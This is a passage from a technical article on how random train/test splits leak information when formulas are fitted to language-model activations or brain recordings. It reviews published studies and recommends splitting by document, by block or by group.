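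The clearest experimental evidence for this kind of leakage comes from neuroscience. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to text, run the same text through a language model, and fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the model's activations. They often take a good fit as evidence that the model and the brain process language in similar ways. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings and found that GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted them best.

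Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-analysed the same recordings. They focused on two experiments in which people read short passages in a brain scanner, one sentence at a time. One had 384 sentences in 96 passages, and the other had 243 sentences in 72 passages. For each sentence, the model also received the earlier sentences of the passage, and the researchers summed its activations over the sentence's tokens. They used these sums to predict the activity in each small region of the brain with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights.

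They compared two ways of splitting the data. The shuffled split, which earlier studies of these recordings had used, assigned sentences at random, so a test sentence could come from the middle of a passage whose other sentences were in the training data. The contiguous split kept every passage whole.

Feghhi and colleagues built control features with no information about language to measure how much a regression could gain from sentence proximity alone. They gave each sentence its own column in a table, with a 1 in that sentence's row and zeros elsewhere, and blurred the 1s into neighbouring rows of the same passage. Sentences close together in a passage therefore had similar features, and sentences from different passages had no features in common.

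With shuffled splits, these features predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did in both experiments. Feghhi and colleagues fitted both sets of features together and calculated how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the control features could also explain. They repeated the analysis on recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, made while people read 52 eight-word sentences.

| Recordings | Rows | Groups | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the control features also explain | Correlation between layer scores under the two splits |
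|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, first experiment | 384 sentences | 96 passages | 81.5% | −0.929 |
| Scans, second experiment | 243 sentences | 72 passages | 62.7% | −0.764 |
| Electrodes | 416 words | 52 sentences | 56.8% | 0.622 |

The last column compares the scores of GPT2-XL's layers under shuffled and contiguous splits. In the scans, the ranking of the layers reversed: the early and late layers scored higher under shuffled splits, and the middle ones under contiguous splits. Choosing a layer by its shuffled score would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst by contiguous score. The 48 layers are not independent comparisons, but the reversal appeared in both experiments.

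The electrode recordings were less affected, and Feghhi and colleagues suggest this is because they are less autocorrelated than scans. In a third dataset, with scans taken every two seconds while people listened to stories, the control features' R² under shuffled splits was 103.6 times GPT2-XL's. The ratio is this large partly because GPT2-XL explained almost none of the variance. GPT2-XL predicted this dataset no better than chance when whole stories were held out.

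### The follow-up and its critics

The same group (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They tried three ways of combining activations over tokens, with and without a penalty on large weights. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL never predicted the recordings significantly better than the control features. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's score fell but was still significantly better than that of the control features, which scored zero.

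The control features score zero on unseen passages, while the stored offsets in the worked example score −0.106. An unseen passage shares no control features with the training passages, so the regression on those features predicts the mean. The inputs to a formula fitted to real activations always have some value, and the formula will turn that value into a meaningless offset instead of predicting the mean.

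The layer ranking also reversed in the scans of people reading. The correlation between layer scores under the two splits was −0.60, −0.86 or −0.85, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the activations. The correlation was negative for two of the three methods in the story-listening scans and positive for all three in the electrode recordings.

Several published conclusions depended on how the data were split. The 2021 study found that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues left out two simple models that ignore context and found this correlation in 6 of 12 comparisons with shuffled splits and in none with contiguous splits.

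The 2021 study also found that models ranked similarly across the three sets of recordings. Hadidi and colleagues reproduced this agreement in every comparison with shuffled splits. With contiguous splits and the same two models left out, the agreement remained in only one of the nine comparisons that used a single way of combining activations. Replication on other data is normally a strong check, but here every dataset had the same flaw. Similarly, a formula search could favour needless terms on two collections of documents if each were split at random.

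Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. They warn against treating all the variance that the control features explain as leakage. Sentences in the same passage also resemble each other in meaning, so some of that variance may be a real response to language, which these datasets can't distinguish from leakage.

Reviewing an earlier version in *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase agreed that researchers should basically never use shuffled splits on such data, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. The recordings came from only five to ten people per dataset, and studies with more people or longer stories had found the link with next-word prediction. Nastase checked selected papers from several other groups and found that they used contiguous splits or separate test stories. The published version limits its conclusions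 to the three datasets and reports that only one of 28 studies using other recordings had shuffled its splits.

Nastase also pointed out a subtler leak. The earlier version had rescaled every feature using its mean and spread over all rows, including the test rows. The published version uses only the training rows. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives similar advice about filters that remove slow drifts, because these filters spread information from one time point to others. In a formula search, the equivalent precaution is to use only the training documents to calculate any average the researcher subtracts from the activations, such as the average at each token position.

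According to *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), the public benchmark Brain-Score now keeps passages, stories and sentences whole when it splits these three sets of recordings.

Binhuraib and colleagues used their LITcoder library to compare splits on longer recordings. One dataset had scans of 18 people listening to a 56-minute story, and the other had scans of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones. A contiguous split still leaves a few test rows with close neighbours in the training data, because the last row of a training block is next to the first row of a test block. Discarding the rows at these boundaries reduced the remaining leakage.

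The contiguous blocks came from the same story or the same section of a book, so these scores don't measure how well the regression would predict a different story. This limitation is important for activations with document-wide offsets, because trimming a few rows at the boundary removes local correlation but leaves the offset on both sides of the split.

### How far this evidence applies to formula search

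All of these comparisons used linear regressions on brain recordings, not formula searches. The recordings, which were the target, would be autocorrelated whatever people were reading, because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity and attention drifts. In a formula search on activations, the target comes from the same network and text as the inputs, so more of the shared variation may be a real relationship that a formula should capture.

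The regressions also had much more capacity to store offsets than a formula with five constants. GPT2-XL supplies 1,600 numbers for each sentence, more than enough to tell 96 passages apart, and the regression has a weight for each number. However, a regression fits one fixed form, while a search tries a huge number of forms and keeps those that best match the training documents' offsets. Ridge regression also has a penalty that holds down weights that add little, while PySR's default loss has no similar penalty for constants.

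These differences make it unsafe to transfer the figures. An 81.5% share in brain scans doesn't mean that leakage accounts for most of a formula's R². The mechanism should carry over, because the covariance behind the bias depends only on how rows relate to each other, and so should the finding that leakage can change rankings. Inflating every score equally would do little harm to a comparison between formulas, but the layer results show that inflation can be uneven enough to reverse the order, and the worked example shows why it should favour longer formulas.

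Before running any search, a researcher can measure how much leakage a table allows by using a simple version of the control features. After making the random split, the researcher predicts each test row's target as the average target of the training rows from the same document, then computes R², which is 0.094 in the running example. If R² is close to zero, document offsets can't inflate a formula's score much. To check for local correlation, the researcher can average only the training rows within a few tokens of the test row. A high R² shows that a random split could raise a false formula's score, but not that it has, because a short formula may be unable to use the same leakage as this baseline.

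### When the errors are uncorrelated

Some statisticians defend random splits for data that are plainly dependent. The best-known case is a note by Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo from 2018 on autoregressive models, which predict each value of a series from earlier values of the same series. The simplest is the AR(1) process introduced earlier,

yᵢ = ρyᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ,

where ρ is the lag-one autocorrelation and εᵢ is the error. Neighbouring values of y may be strongly correlated, but if the model includes enough earlier values, the errors are not. Bergmeir and colleagues argued that ordinary cross-validation works in this case. In the terms used above, the model has no offset left to store, because the inputs already account for everything that persists.

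Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, traces the argument back to a 1992 paper by Burman and Nolan and disputes it. Suppose the researcher leaves out one row at a time, and let μ̃ᵢ be the prediction for row i from a model fitted to all the other rows. The expected cross-validated error is then

σ² + D − 2 × (average of E[μ̃ᵢεᵢ]),

where σ² is the variance of the errors and D is the average squared distance between the predictions and the best possible ones. Cross-validation picks the right model on average if the last term is zero. According to Lusompa, the earlier papers assumed that it was zero, exactly or approximately, and analysed only how correlated errors would affect D.

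For an autoregressive model, the term is generally not zero. The error in row i is part of yᵢ, and yᵢ is the input for row i + 1, which stays in the training data when row i is left out. The fitted value of ρ therefore depends on the held-out error, even if no error can be predicted from the past. The last row is the only exception, because no later row uses its value as input. Lusompa adds that the bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one is selected.

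This is the same kind of covariance that Rabinowicz and Rosset found, but it is probably a much smaller problem here. Lusompa shows that the bias exists but doesn't estimate its size, and notes that it disappears under general conditions as the series grows. The conclusion of Bergmeir and colleagues is therefore a reasonable approximation for a long series with uncorrelated errors. Leakage through document offsets, however, doesn't disappear when the researcher records more tokens per document.

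Formulas for activations seldom meet the condition of uncorrelated errors, because their residuals usually stay correlated within a document. A typical search doesn't use the target's own earlier values as inputs, so the formula has no term for what carries over from one token to the next. Lusompa's objection may also apply. The bias would vanish if the errors were unrelated to the inputs at every row, past and future, but attention can carry what the formula omits at one token into the activations at later tokens.

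Uncorrelated residuals do not justify a random split if they come from that split's own test rows, because the leak hides the correlation. In the worked example, the stored offsets cancel the real ones, and the within-document correlation of the test residuals is only 0.006. On unseen documents, each residual contains both the new document's offset and the wrongly applied old one, and the residuals' within-document correlation is 0.19.

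## Published formula searches and how they sampled their data

Researchers have run few formula searches on neural networks, and their sampling methods differ widely. A row of data may be a token from a Wikipedia article, a point on an orbit, an addition problem, or an entry in a complete list of inputs. How well the data support a formula depends on how many separate articles, orbits or numbers the rows come from, and on whether the test used new ones.

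### Replacing the layers of a language model

In the search closest to the running example, Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to replace feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each block turns a vector of 1,536 numbers into another of the same length. That is far too many numbers for a formula search, so they compressed the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 32 components of each block's input and 8 of its output, and ran a separate search for each output component, for a total of 224 searches.

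The Wikipedia text came from WikiText-2. Tan and colleagues took a random chunk of 750,000 characters (about 178,000 tokens) from the training split and fitted the formulas to 6,000 tokens drawn at random from that chunk. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), which introduced WikiText-2, lists 600 training articles with 2,088,628 words and punctuation marks, an average of about 3,480 per article. If each word or punctuation mark takes up five characters, including spaces, a continuous chunk of 750,000 characters would hold roughly 43 articles, and each article would supply about 140 of the 6,000 sampled tokens.

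The table gives the effective sample size for a mean, or for the slope on an input that is constant within each article.

| Within-article correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 7.9 | 760 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 42.6 | 140 |

The true ρ is unknown and probably differs between layers. The sampled tokens are about 30 positions apart on average, so ρ would mostly reflect article-wide offsets. If ρ is 0.1, drawing ten tokens from each of the 600 training articles instead would raise the effective sample size from about 400 to 3,200.

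With so few articles, luck can raise the best R² considerably. If a search tried a million unrelated formulas that were constant within articles, the best would reach an R² of about 0.05 on these rows, about twice the figure for the 100 documents in the running example.

The test avoided the leak that a random split of tokens would have caused. Tan and colleagues measured the modified model's performance on WikiText-2's separate test split, and the published counts indicate that no article is in two splits. The larger version of the dataset has 28,475 training, 60 validation and 60 test articles, which add up to the 28,595 articles that the dataset's creators selected from Wikipedia. WikiText-2 uses the same validation and test articles, and its 600 training articles presumably come from the larger training set.

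Tan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The unmodified model scored 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced blocks with formulas, kept the blocks but compressed their inputs and outputs, or skipped the blocks. They began with the layers where replacement did the least harm.

| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Blocks skipped |
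|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

These results support the claim that, on unseen Wikipedia articles, replacing the blocks with formulas raises perplexity less than skipping them. They are much weaker evidence that the formulas describe what the blocks compute. With one layer changed, the formulas undo only about a fifth of the perplexity increase caused by skipping it. With ten layers changed, they do far better than the real blocks with compressed inputs and outputs, so they can't be close copies of those compressed blocks. Perplexity also can't show whether each term in a formula is needed, because it measures the performance of the whole model.

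### The failure in layer 1

Tan and colleagues also replaced each layer on its own. In layers 2 to 26, the formulas and compression alone raised perplexity by similar amounts, never more than 0.22 apart. In layer 1, the second layer of the model, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982. (The table's caption attributes these figures to the validation set, but the accompanying text attributes them to the test set. If the test articles also determined the order in which layers were replaced, the final scores are slightly too favourable.)

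The cause of the collapse in the model's predictions is not established. Formulas that had stored article offsets would do worse on new articles, but the losses in the earlier worked examples were modest. The permitted operators included 1/x, which could have contributed because it gives enormous values when a new input makes a denominator close to zero. It is also possible that a few tokens have extremely large activations and the sample of 6,000 contained too few of them. The search may also have found poor formulas.

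Measuring the formulas' errors on different sets of tokens would help distinguish these explanations. Large errors on the 6,000 fitted tokens would suggest that the search had failed. If the errors were small on those tokens but large on others from the same articles, near-zero denominators or rare activations would be more likely causes. If the errors became large only on new articles, dependence between rows would be the most likely cause.

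### New trajectories and freely chosen inputs

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how much the choice of test group can matter. They trained a network on one simulated trajectory of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so that tiny differences grow quickly. They then substituted formulas for the part of the network that had learned the motion.

The original network made the best predictions on the training trajectory, but the formulas had a much lower average error over 200 new trajectories with random starting points. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the training trajectory. Each trajectory is a group in this data, and a test on more points from the training trajectory would have favoured the network. The more flexible model here was a neural network rather than a long formula, but leakage can hide this kind of reversal.

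Researchers who can choose the inputs can avoid dependence between rows. Tan and colleagues trained networks to solve the equations for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator, then evaluated each network at 5,000 points drawn uniformly at random. The formula searches recovered the correct general form in all three cases.

The oscillator formula gave a frequency of 19.625, while the true value is about 19.900. Tan and colleagues explain that the formula left out a small shift in the wave's timing, and the fit partly compensated by lowering the frequency. Independent rows don't prevent this kind of error, and adding more wouldn't remove it.

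### An over-complex formula without document offsets

Tan and colleagues also searched for formulas that reproduced the answers a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave to arithmetic questions. The model added and multiplied three-digit numbers, converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counted the 1s in six-digit binary strings. Each row was a separate question in fixed wording, so the data had no document offsets for a formula to store.

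The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's score selected a longer one each time. Tan and colleagues infer that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors. For multiplication, the selected formula can be rewritten as

x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀).

The first term is the correct product. The second is large only when its denominator is close to zero, which happens at four of the 900 three-digit values of x₀: 132, 223, 842 and 933. At these four values, the second term is at least about 90 times x₁ in absolute value, even allowing for the rounding of the published constants. At every other value, it is less than 4 times x₁.

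The extra term therefore makes a large difference for only four numbers. It seems more likely to be fitting a few very wrong answers in the sample than a general bias in how the model multiplies. A few huge errors can dominate the loss, so a term that removes them can greatly improve the score. Testing the model on new questions containing those four numbers would show whether it really fails on them. Because the questions are separate, an ordinary random split would be a reasonable test here.

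The counting task is limited differently, because only 64 strings of six binary digits exist. The model always chose the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same question. The search therefore had at most 64 distinct rows, however many questions it used. The selected formula has six fitted constants and ignores the last two digits of the string. Asking about all 64 strings would give a complete record of the model's answers to this wording, with no need to sample.

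### Five laws of gravity from one network

A formula that describes a network should stay much the same from one sample to the next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, checked this for a transformer trained to predict simulated planetary orbits. The transformer's predictions of future positions had an R² above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

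They trained the network further to predict the strength of the force, then used PySR to find a formula for its predictions in terms of the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, including, omitting constant factors, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out the distance, and none contained all three variables.

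For comparison, Vafa and colleagues ran the same searches on a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The searches recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it closely.

Vafa and colleagues drew all five of their samples, which they call "galaxies", from the same test data, so the samples are not separate groups. According to their appendix, they narrowed the data to 5,000 time steps from 1,000 solar systems, then drew 1,000 points at random for each sample. If the time steps were spread evenly across the solar systems, each sampled point would share its solar system with an average of 0.8 other points in the sample. The design effect would then be at most about 1.8, so dependence within the samples is unlikely to explain the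 strange formulas.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the same trained network made all the predictions, and the samples differed only by chance. A simpler reading is that no short formula described the network's predictions well, so each search returned a different formula that fit poorly. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, says it remained unclear why the transformer failed to learn gravity.

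This stability test is easier to pass with random samples from shared solar systems than with separate groups, so failing it is strong evidence against all five formulas. A formula that passed might still not hold for solar systems outside the test data.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial language models the orbits from five solar systems, with 450 observations per system, and asked them to fill in missing force values. This produced 2,250 rows per model, but the masses never change within a solar system, so each formula's dependence on mass is based on only five pairs of values. Vafa and colleagues call the experiment small-scale and caution that these formulas may be simpler than the transformer's because there were fewer solar systems.

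### Ten thousand prompts and one hundred numbers

Repeating inputs across prompts can also make a small sample look large. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 99. Their 10,000 prompts covered every combination, so each value of a appeared in 100 prompts. They modelled the activation at the token for a as a weighted sum of a and sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a generalised helix. They chose this form after studying the activations, not through an automated formula search, but the sampling problem is the same.

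In each prompt, a comes before b, so changing b has no effect on the activation at a's position. The 10,000 prompts therefore give only 100 distinct activations there, each repeated 100 times, and ρ is 1 when the rows are grouped by the value of a.

Only eight of the helix's nine functions contribute, because a sine wave with period 2 is zero at every whole number. Eight arbitrary functions would explain about 8% of the variance in 100 unrelated values, but less than 0.1% in 10,000 independent ones. A random split of the prompts would put copies of nearly every activation in both the training and test sets.

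Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this by splitting the numbers instead of the prompts. They fitted the helix to 80% of the values of a and tested it on the other 20%. For each test, they ran a model on a prompt with a different first number, replaced the activation for that number with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how far the model's score for the correct answer recovered. On the unseen numbers, the helix still did better than a PCA approximation with the same number of components.

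They also fitted the helix after shuffling the order of the numbers, which keeps the helix's flexibility but breaks its link to the real values. The shuffled helix had no useful effect on the model's answers. This test serves the same purpose as a null search and suggests that the original result didn't come from the helix's flexibility alone.

These checks support the helix for numbers below 100 in the prompts tested. The unseen numbers lay among the fitted ones, so the split tested interpolation rather than extrapolation to larger numbers. In GPT-J, one of the models, activations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, so the same helix may not continue past there. The helix also did worse than PCA on three of five other numerical tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

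One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's results depended on how many numbers they analysed. A wave with period 2 stood out in the spectrum for 360 numbers but not for 361. This is probably partly because a standard Fourier transform has a component with a period of exactly 2 only when the number of values is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge the sensitivity and rely on interventions to show that the model uses the period-2 component.

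They also warn that a high R² can be misleading. A straight-line fit to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, but when they used this line to do addition, it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors along the line were enough to give the wrong whole number.

### When researchers can test every input

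A study that covers every possible input has no sampling error. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

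They worked out from the network's weights and activations that it represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. Its score for each possible answer c is approximately

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the αₖ are five fitted constants. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores for all pairs and all answers, about 1.44 million numbers.

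These scores are far from independent, since every value of a appears in 113 pairs. But there is no larger population to estimate, so the 95% has no sampling error, and a confidence interval and effective sample size are unnecessary. The other 5% is a real difference between the formula and this network. Nanda and colleagues also tested the formula by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

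Even a sample that includes every possible input covers only one trained network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later studies in which different training settings produced different internal mechanisms for the same task.

A complete list does not guarantee a simple formula either. In earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime, networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much more complicated method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this complexity came from the choice of building blocks. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of one suitably chosen number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size made a few frequencies enough to describe the network's representation. A search restricted to the wrong building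 blocks can therefore return a needlessly long formula even with perfect data.

### A network designed for formula search

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changed the network to make the search easier. Its Discrete Transformer stores intermediate results as separate numbers instead of mixing them in one long vector. The attention blocks mainly copy single values from one position to another. The feed-forward blocks consist of small units that usually take two stored numbers and produce one. Gradually changing the sampling procedure during training forces each unit to settle on specific inputs.

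After training, they recorded each unit's inputs and outputs on validation data and used PySR to find a formula for the unit. They used statistical tests to identify what each attention block copies, then combined the results into a short program. On 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted program scored 100% on test data. It also closely reproduced five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average.

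The rows came from ten-token sequences, so neighbouring rows may well be related. This matters much less here than in a language model, because the search receives every number that the unit uses. A formula of the right form can leave almost no residual, and no omitted variable creates a shared offset for extra terms to fit. In the Qwen search, by contrast, the formulas received only 32 components of a 1,536-number input, and the information those components miss may persist through an article.

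An exact fit doesn't identify a unique formula. For the task of checking whether two binary digits, x and y, differ, Zhang and colleagues recovered x + y − 2xy. Both this formula and (x − y)² are correct for all four possible pairs, so collecting more rows can't distinguish them.

The design also limits what the network can compute. When a task required a three-way combination of digits, a small network failed with two-input units but succeeded with three-input units. Among the standard tasks, the extracted programs were right only 67% of the time on div_3 and 2% of the time on magnetic, a physics task.

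Accurate programs could also be needlessly long. In larger networks, several units often learned the same operation, and the program for adding the last two numbers grew to 78 lines. Penalizing the weights of the final output layer during training cut it to 22 lines while keeping the error low. The extra length came from redundancy in the network, so a better split of the data would not have removed it.

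## Block and grouped splits

Dividing the data by group, with each group kept entirely in one part, fixes the leak in a random split. The researcher then has to decide what counts as a group, and may have only a few groups left for the final test.

### Choosing the groups

The right group depends on what the formula is supposed to generalise to.

| The formula should hold for | Keep whole |
|---|---|
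| More tokens from the recorded documents | Nothing (a random split is correct) |
| New documents from the same sources | Each document |
| New sources | Each website, book or author |
| New wordings of a task | Each prompt template |
| New numbers in a fixed prompt | Each distinct input value |

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, give ecologists similar advice. They recommend measuring dependence in the raw data as well as in the residuals, because a model can fit the dependence through its inputs and leave residuals that look independent. If groups are nested, such as documents within websites, they advise splitting at least at the level that varies most. When in doubt, the broader group is safer. They argue that a slightly pessimistic score does less harm than unwarranted confidence.

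Groups that share text belong in the same part of the split. For example, two documents may quote the same press release, or two templates may differ by one word. The researcher can link every pair of documents that share a long run of tokens, say 30, and treat all documents connected by a chain of links as one group. If A shares a passage with B, and B shares another with C, all three go into the same part.

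Merging doesn't work when every prompt combines a template with a name. With 50 templates and 40 names, chains of shared templates and names connect all 2,000 prompts into one group. The researcher can instead set aside 10 templates and 8 names, test on the 80 prompts that combine them, and search on the 1,280 prompts that use neither. This discards the other 640 prompts, about a third of the data, because each shares a template or a name with the test prompts.

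The researcher then assigns whole groups at random to three parts, one each for search, selection and the final test. If some documents are code and others prose, they can assign each type separately so that every part contains both. Roberts and colleagues also suggest drawing many random assignments and keeping the one whose parts have the most similar inputs.

### What each part is for

Each part has its own job:

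1. On the search documents, the researcher computes any averages to subtract, fits any dimension reduction, shortlists the inputs, runs the formula search and fits the constants.
2. On the selection documents, the researcher computes the error of every formula on the Pareto front and chooses one.
3. On the test documents, the researcher applies the chosen formula, with all earlier steps frozen, and computes the score once.

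Preprocessing the data before the split can bias the estimated error, even if it never uses the target. Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, studied three such steps, including rescaling the inputs and selecting those with the highest variance, and found that the bias could be substantial in either direction. Principal component analysis, which Tan and colleagues used to compress the inputs of their language-model searches, should likewise be fitted after the split, using only the training data.

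PySR's default score uses only the search rows, so choosing a formula from the Pareto front by that score skips the second step. Changing the permitted operators after seeing the selection errors also counts as selection. If the researcher changes anything after seeing the test score, the test documents become selection documents, and another test requires new documents.

Once the form is final, the researcher can refit its constants on the search and selection documents together before testing it. This makes the constants more precise without using the test documents.

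### Sixty, twenty and twenty documents

In the running example, a 60/20/20 split by document leaves 60 documents (12,000 rows) for the search and 20 documents (4,000 rows) for each of the other parts. The search loses some information this way. For a quantity that is constant within documents, its effective sample size is 574, compared with about 930 for a random 60% of the tokens from all 100 documents.

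In the earlier case, a true law explains 30% of the target's variance, document offsets explain 10% and noise makes up the rest. The task now is to use the 20 selection documents to separate the law from longer formulas that add useless terms. The table shows how much R² each longer formula loses on new documents, and how precise an estimate of that loss 20 documents give.

| Addition to the law | Average loss in R² | Standard error of the measured loss | Chance that the longer formula still wins |
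|---|---|---|---|
| Ten useless constants | 0.021 | 0.022 | About 17% |
| One stored offset per search document | 0.103 | 0.056 | About 2% |

The grouped split removes the bias towards longer formulas, but it is noisy. A common safeguard is to keep the shorter formula unless the longer one reduces the error by more than one standard error. This standard error is the standard deviation of the per-document differences between the two formulas' errors, divided by √20. The rule selects the formula with ten useless constants only about 2% of the time.

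The final score needs a measure of spread too. For each test document g, the researcher can compute

R²_g = 1 − (mean squared error in document g) / V,

where V is the target's variance in the search documents. Using each document's own variance instead would change the scale from one document to the next. For the true law, these 20 scores average about 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The standard error of their average is 0.16/√20, or 0.035, more than twice the 0.016 that a calculation with 4,000 independent rows would give. With the t multiplier for 20 groups, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.37.

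A report of this result should give the number of test documents, the average, the interval, and the lowest and highest document scores. Recording ten times as many tokens from the same 20 documents would reduce the standard error only from 0.035 to 0.032.

Cross-validation by document makes fuller use of the data. The researcher divides the documents into five sets and holds out each set in turn, so all 100 serve as test documents. But this takes five searches, and each may return a different formula. The average score then measures the search procedure rather than any one formula.

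### Blocks and gaps in one long text

When a recording comes from a single text, such as a book, a block split cuts the sequence into contiguous stretches and assigns each whole stretch to search, selection or test.

Test tokens near the edges of a block can still be correlated with training tokens in the next block. If correlation fades within r tokens and each block has B tokens, this affects about 2r/B of the tokens in a test block between two training blocks. With r at 200 and B at 2,000, that is 20%. The researcher can make the blocks much longer or discard a gap of r tokens at each edge.

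Roberts and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 simulated landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, where residuals were correlated over a range of about ten cells. Blocks had to be substantially larger than this range to estimate the error well, while a discarded buffer of about ten cells was enough.

The measured range of the correlation is only a minimum. In a study of Douglas-fir habitat, Roberts and colleagues found almost no residual correlation beyond 220 km, but accuracy kept falling as they moved the training and test data much farther apart than that. They suggest that the model had fitted regional patterns, so the residuals did not show the longer-range dependence.

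The gap also has to be larger than the overlap between context windows. Otherwise the network computes training and test activations partly from the same text, even if the measured correlation has already faded. The size of the gap depends on how the researcher recorded the activations:

- If a 512-token window slides one token at a time, two rows share text unless they are at least 512 positions apart, so the gap must contain at least 511 tokens.
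- If each window starts 256 tokens after the last, the researcher has to drop one whole window between the parts. Without this gap, the same tokens would appear in both.
- If windows don't overlap, the split can fall between two windows, and the correlation alone sets the gap.
- If the network reads the whole text in one pass, later activations can draw on everything before them, so no gap removes the overlap. The researcher has to run each block through the network separately.

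Gaps between blocks remove a larger share of the rows when the blocks are short. Cutting a 100,000-token book into three long stretches takes two gaps of 511 tokens and loses about 1% of the rows. Cutting it into 50 blocks with a gap at every boundary loses 25%, but each part of the split then includes rows from the beginning, middle and end of the book.

Scattering single test tokens through the text is even worse. With 20% of tokens in the test set and a gap of five tokens on either side of each test token, only about 9% of the rows would remain for the search.

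A gap cannot remove a component that the whole document shares. In the earlier example, where the autocorrelation at lag k is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ, a gap of 20 tokens reduces the local part to less than a millionth but leaves the constant 0.1 unchanged. Removing this leak requires testing on other documents. If all the data come from one book, the score measures how well the formula predicts that book, however many blocks the researcher uses.

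### Thinning and averaging

A table still needs a grouped split even if its rows are first thinned to remove dependence, for example by keeping every tenth token, because thinning leaves the document offsets in place.

Keeping one token per document makes the rows independent if the documents are independent. But it leaves only 100 rows in the running example, and the best of a million unrelated formulas would then reach an R² of about 0.22 by chance. With all 20,000 rows, the best would reach only about 0.0014 if the formulas' outputs varied independently from token to token.

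Averaging replaces each document's rows with their mean. If the law's input varies independently from token to token, averaging cancels most of that variation but leaves the offset. The law that explained 30% of the variance between tokens would then explain 1.4% of the variance between document means.

Averaging can also change the form of a law. Suppose the target is x², and x equals 1 at half of a document's tokens and 3 at the other half. The average x is 2 and the average target is 5 rather than 4, so the averages don't fit the same law.

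Both methods are harmless for exact copies. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition prompts, keeping one copy of each activation at the first number would lose no information. When the rows are not exact copies, it is usually better to keep them all in the search and account for the groups in the split and the intervals.

### Refitting the constants in each group

If a formula is a general law, its constants should be about the same in every document. The researcher can check this by keeping the chosen form, refitting its constants on each document that was not used in the search, and comparing the values.

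Suppose the law in the running example is y = βx + c, where x has a variance of 1 and β is about 0.55. With 200 tokens per document and a noise variance of 0.6, chance alone gives each fitted slope a standard error of √(0.6/200), or 0.055. For 20 documents, the researcher computes

Q = Σ_g (β̂_g − β̄)² / 0.055²,

where β̂_g is the slope in document g and β̄ is the average slope. If the true slope is the same everywhere, Q should be about 19, and it exceeds 30 only 5% of the time. If the fitted slopes had a standard deviation of 0.15, Q would be about 140, which would be strong evidence that the slope changes between documents. Local correlation in the residuals would make the standard error larger than 0.055, so the researcher should correct for it first.

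The constant c is an exception. It absorbs each document's offset, so it should vary with a standard deviation of about 0.32 even if the law is right.

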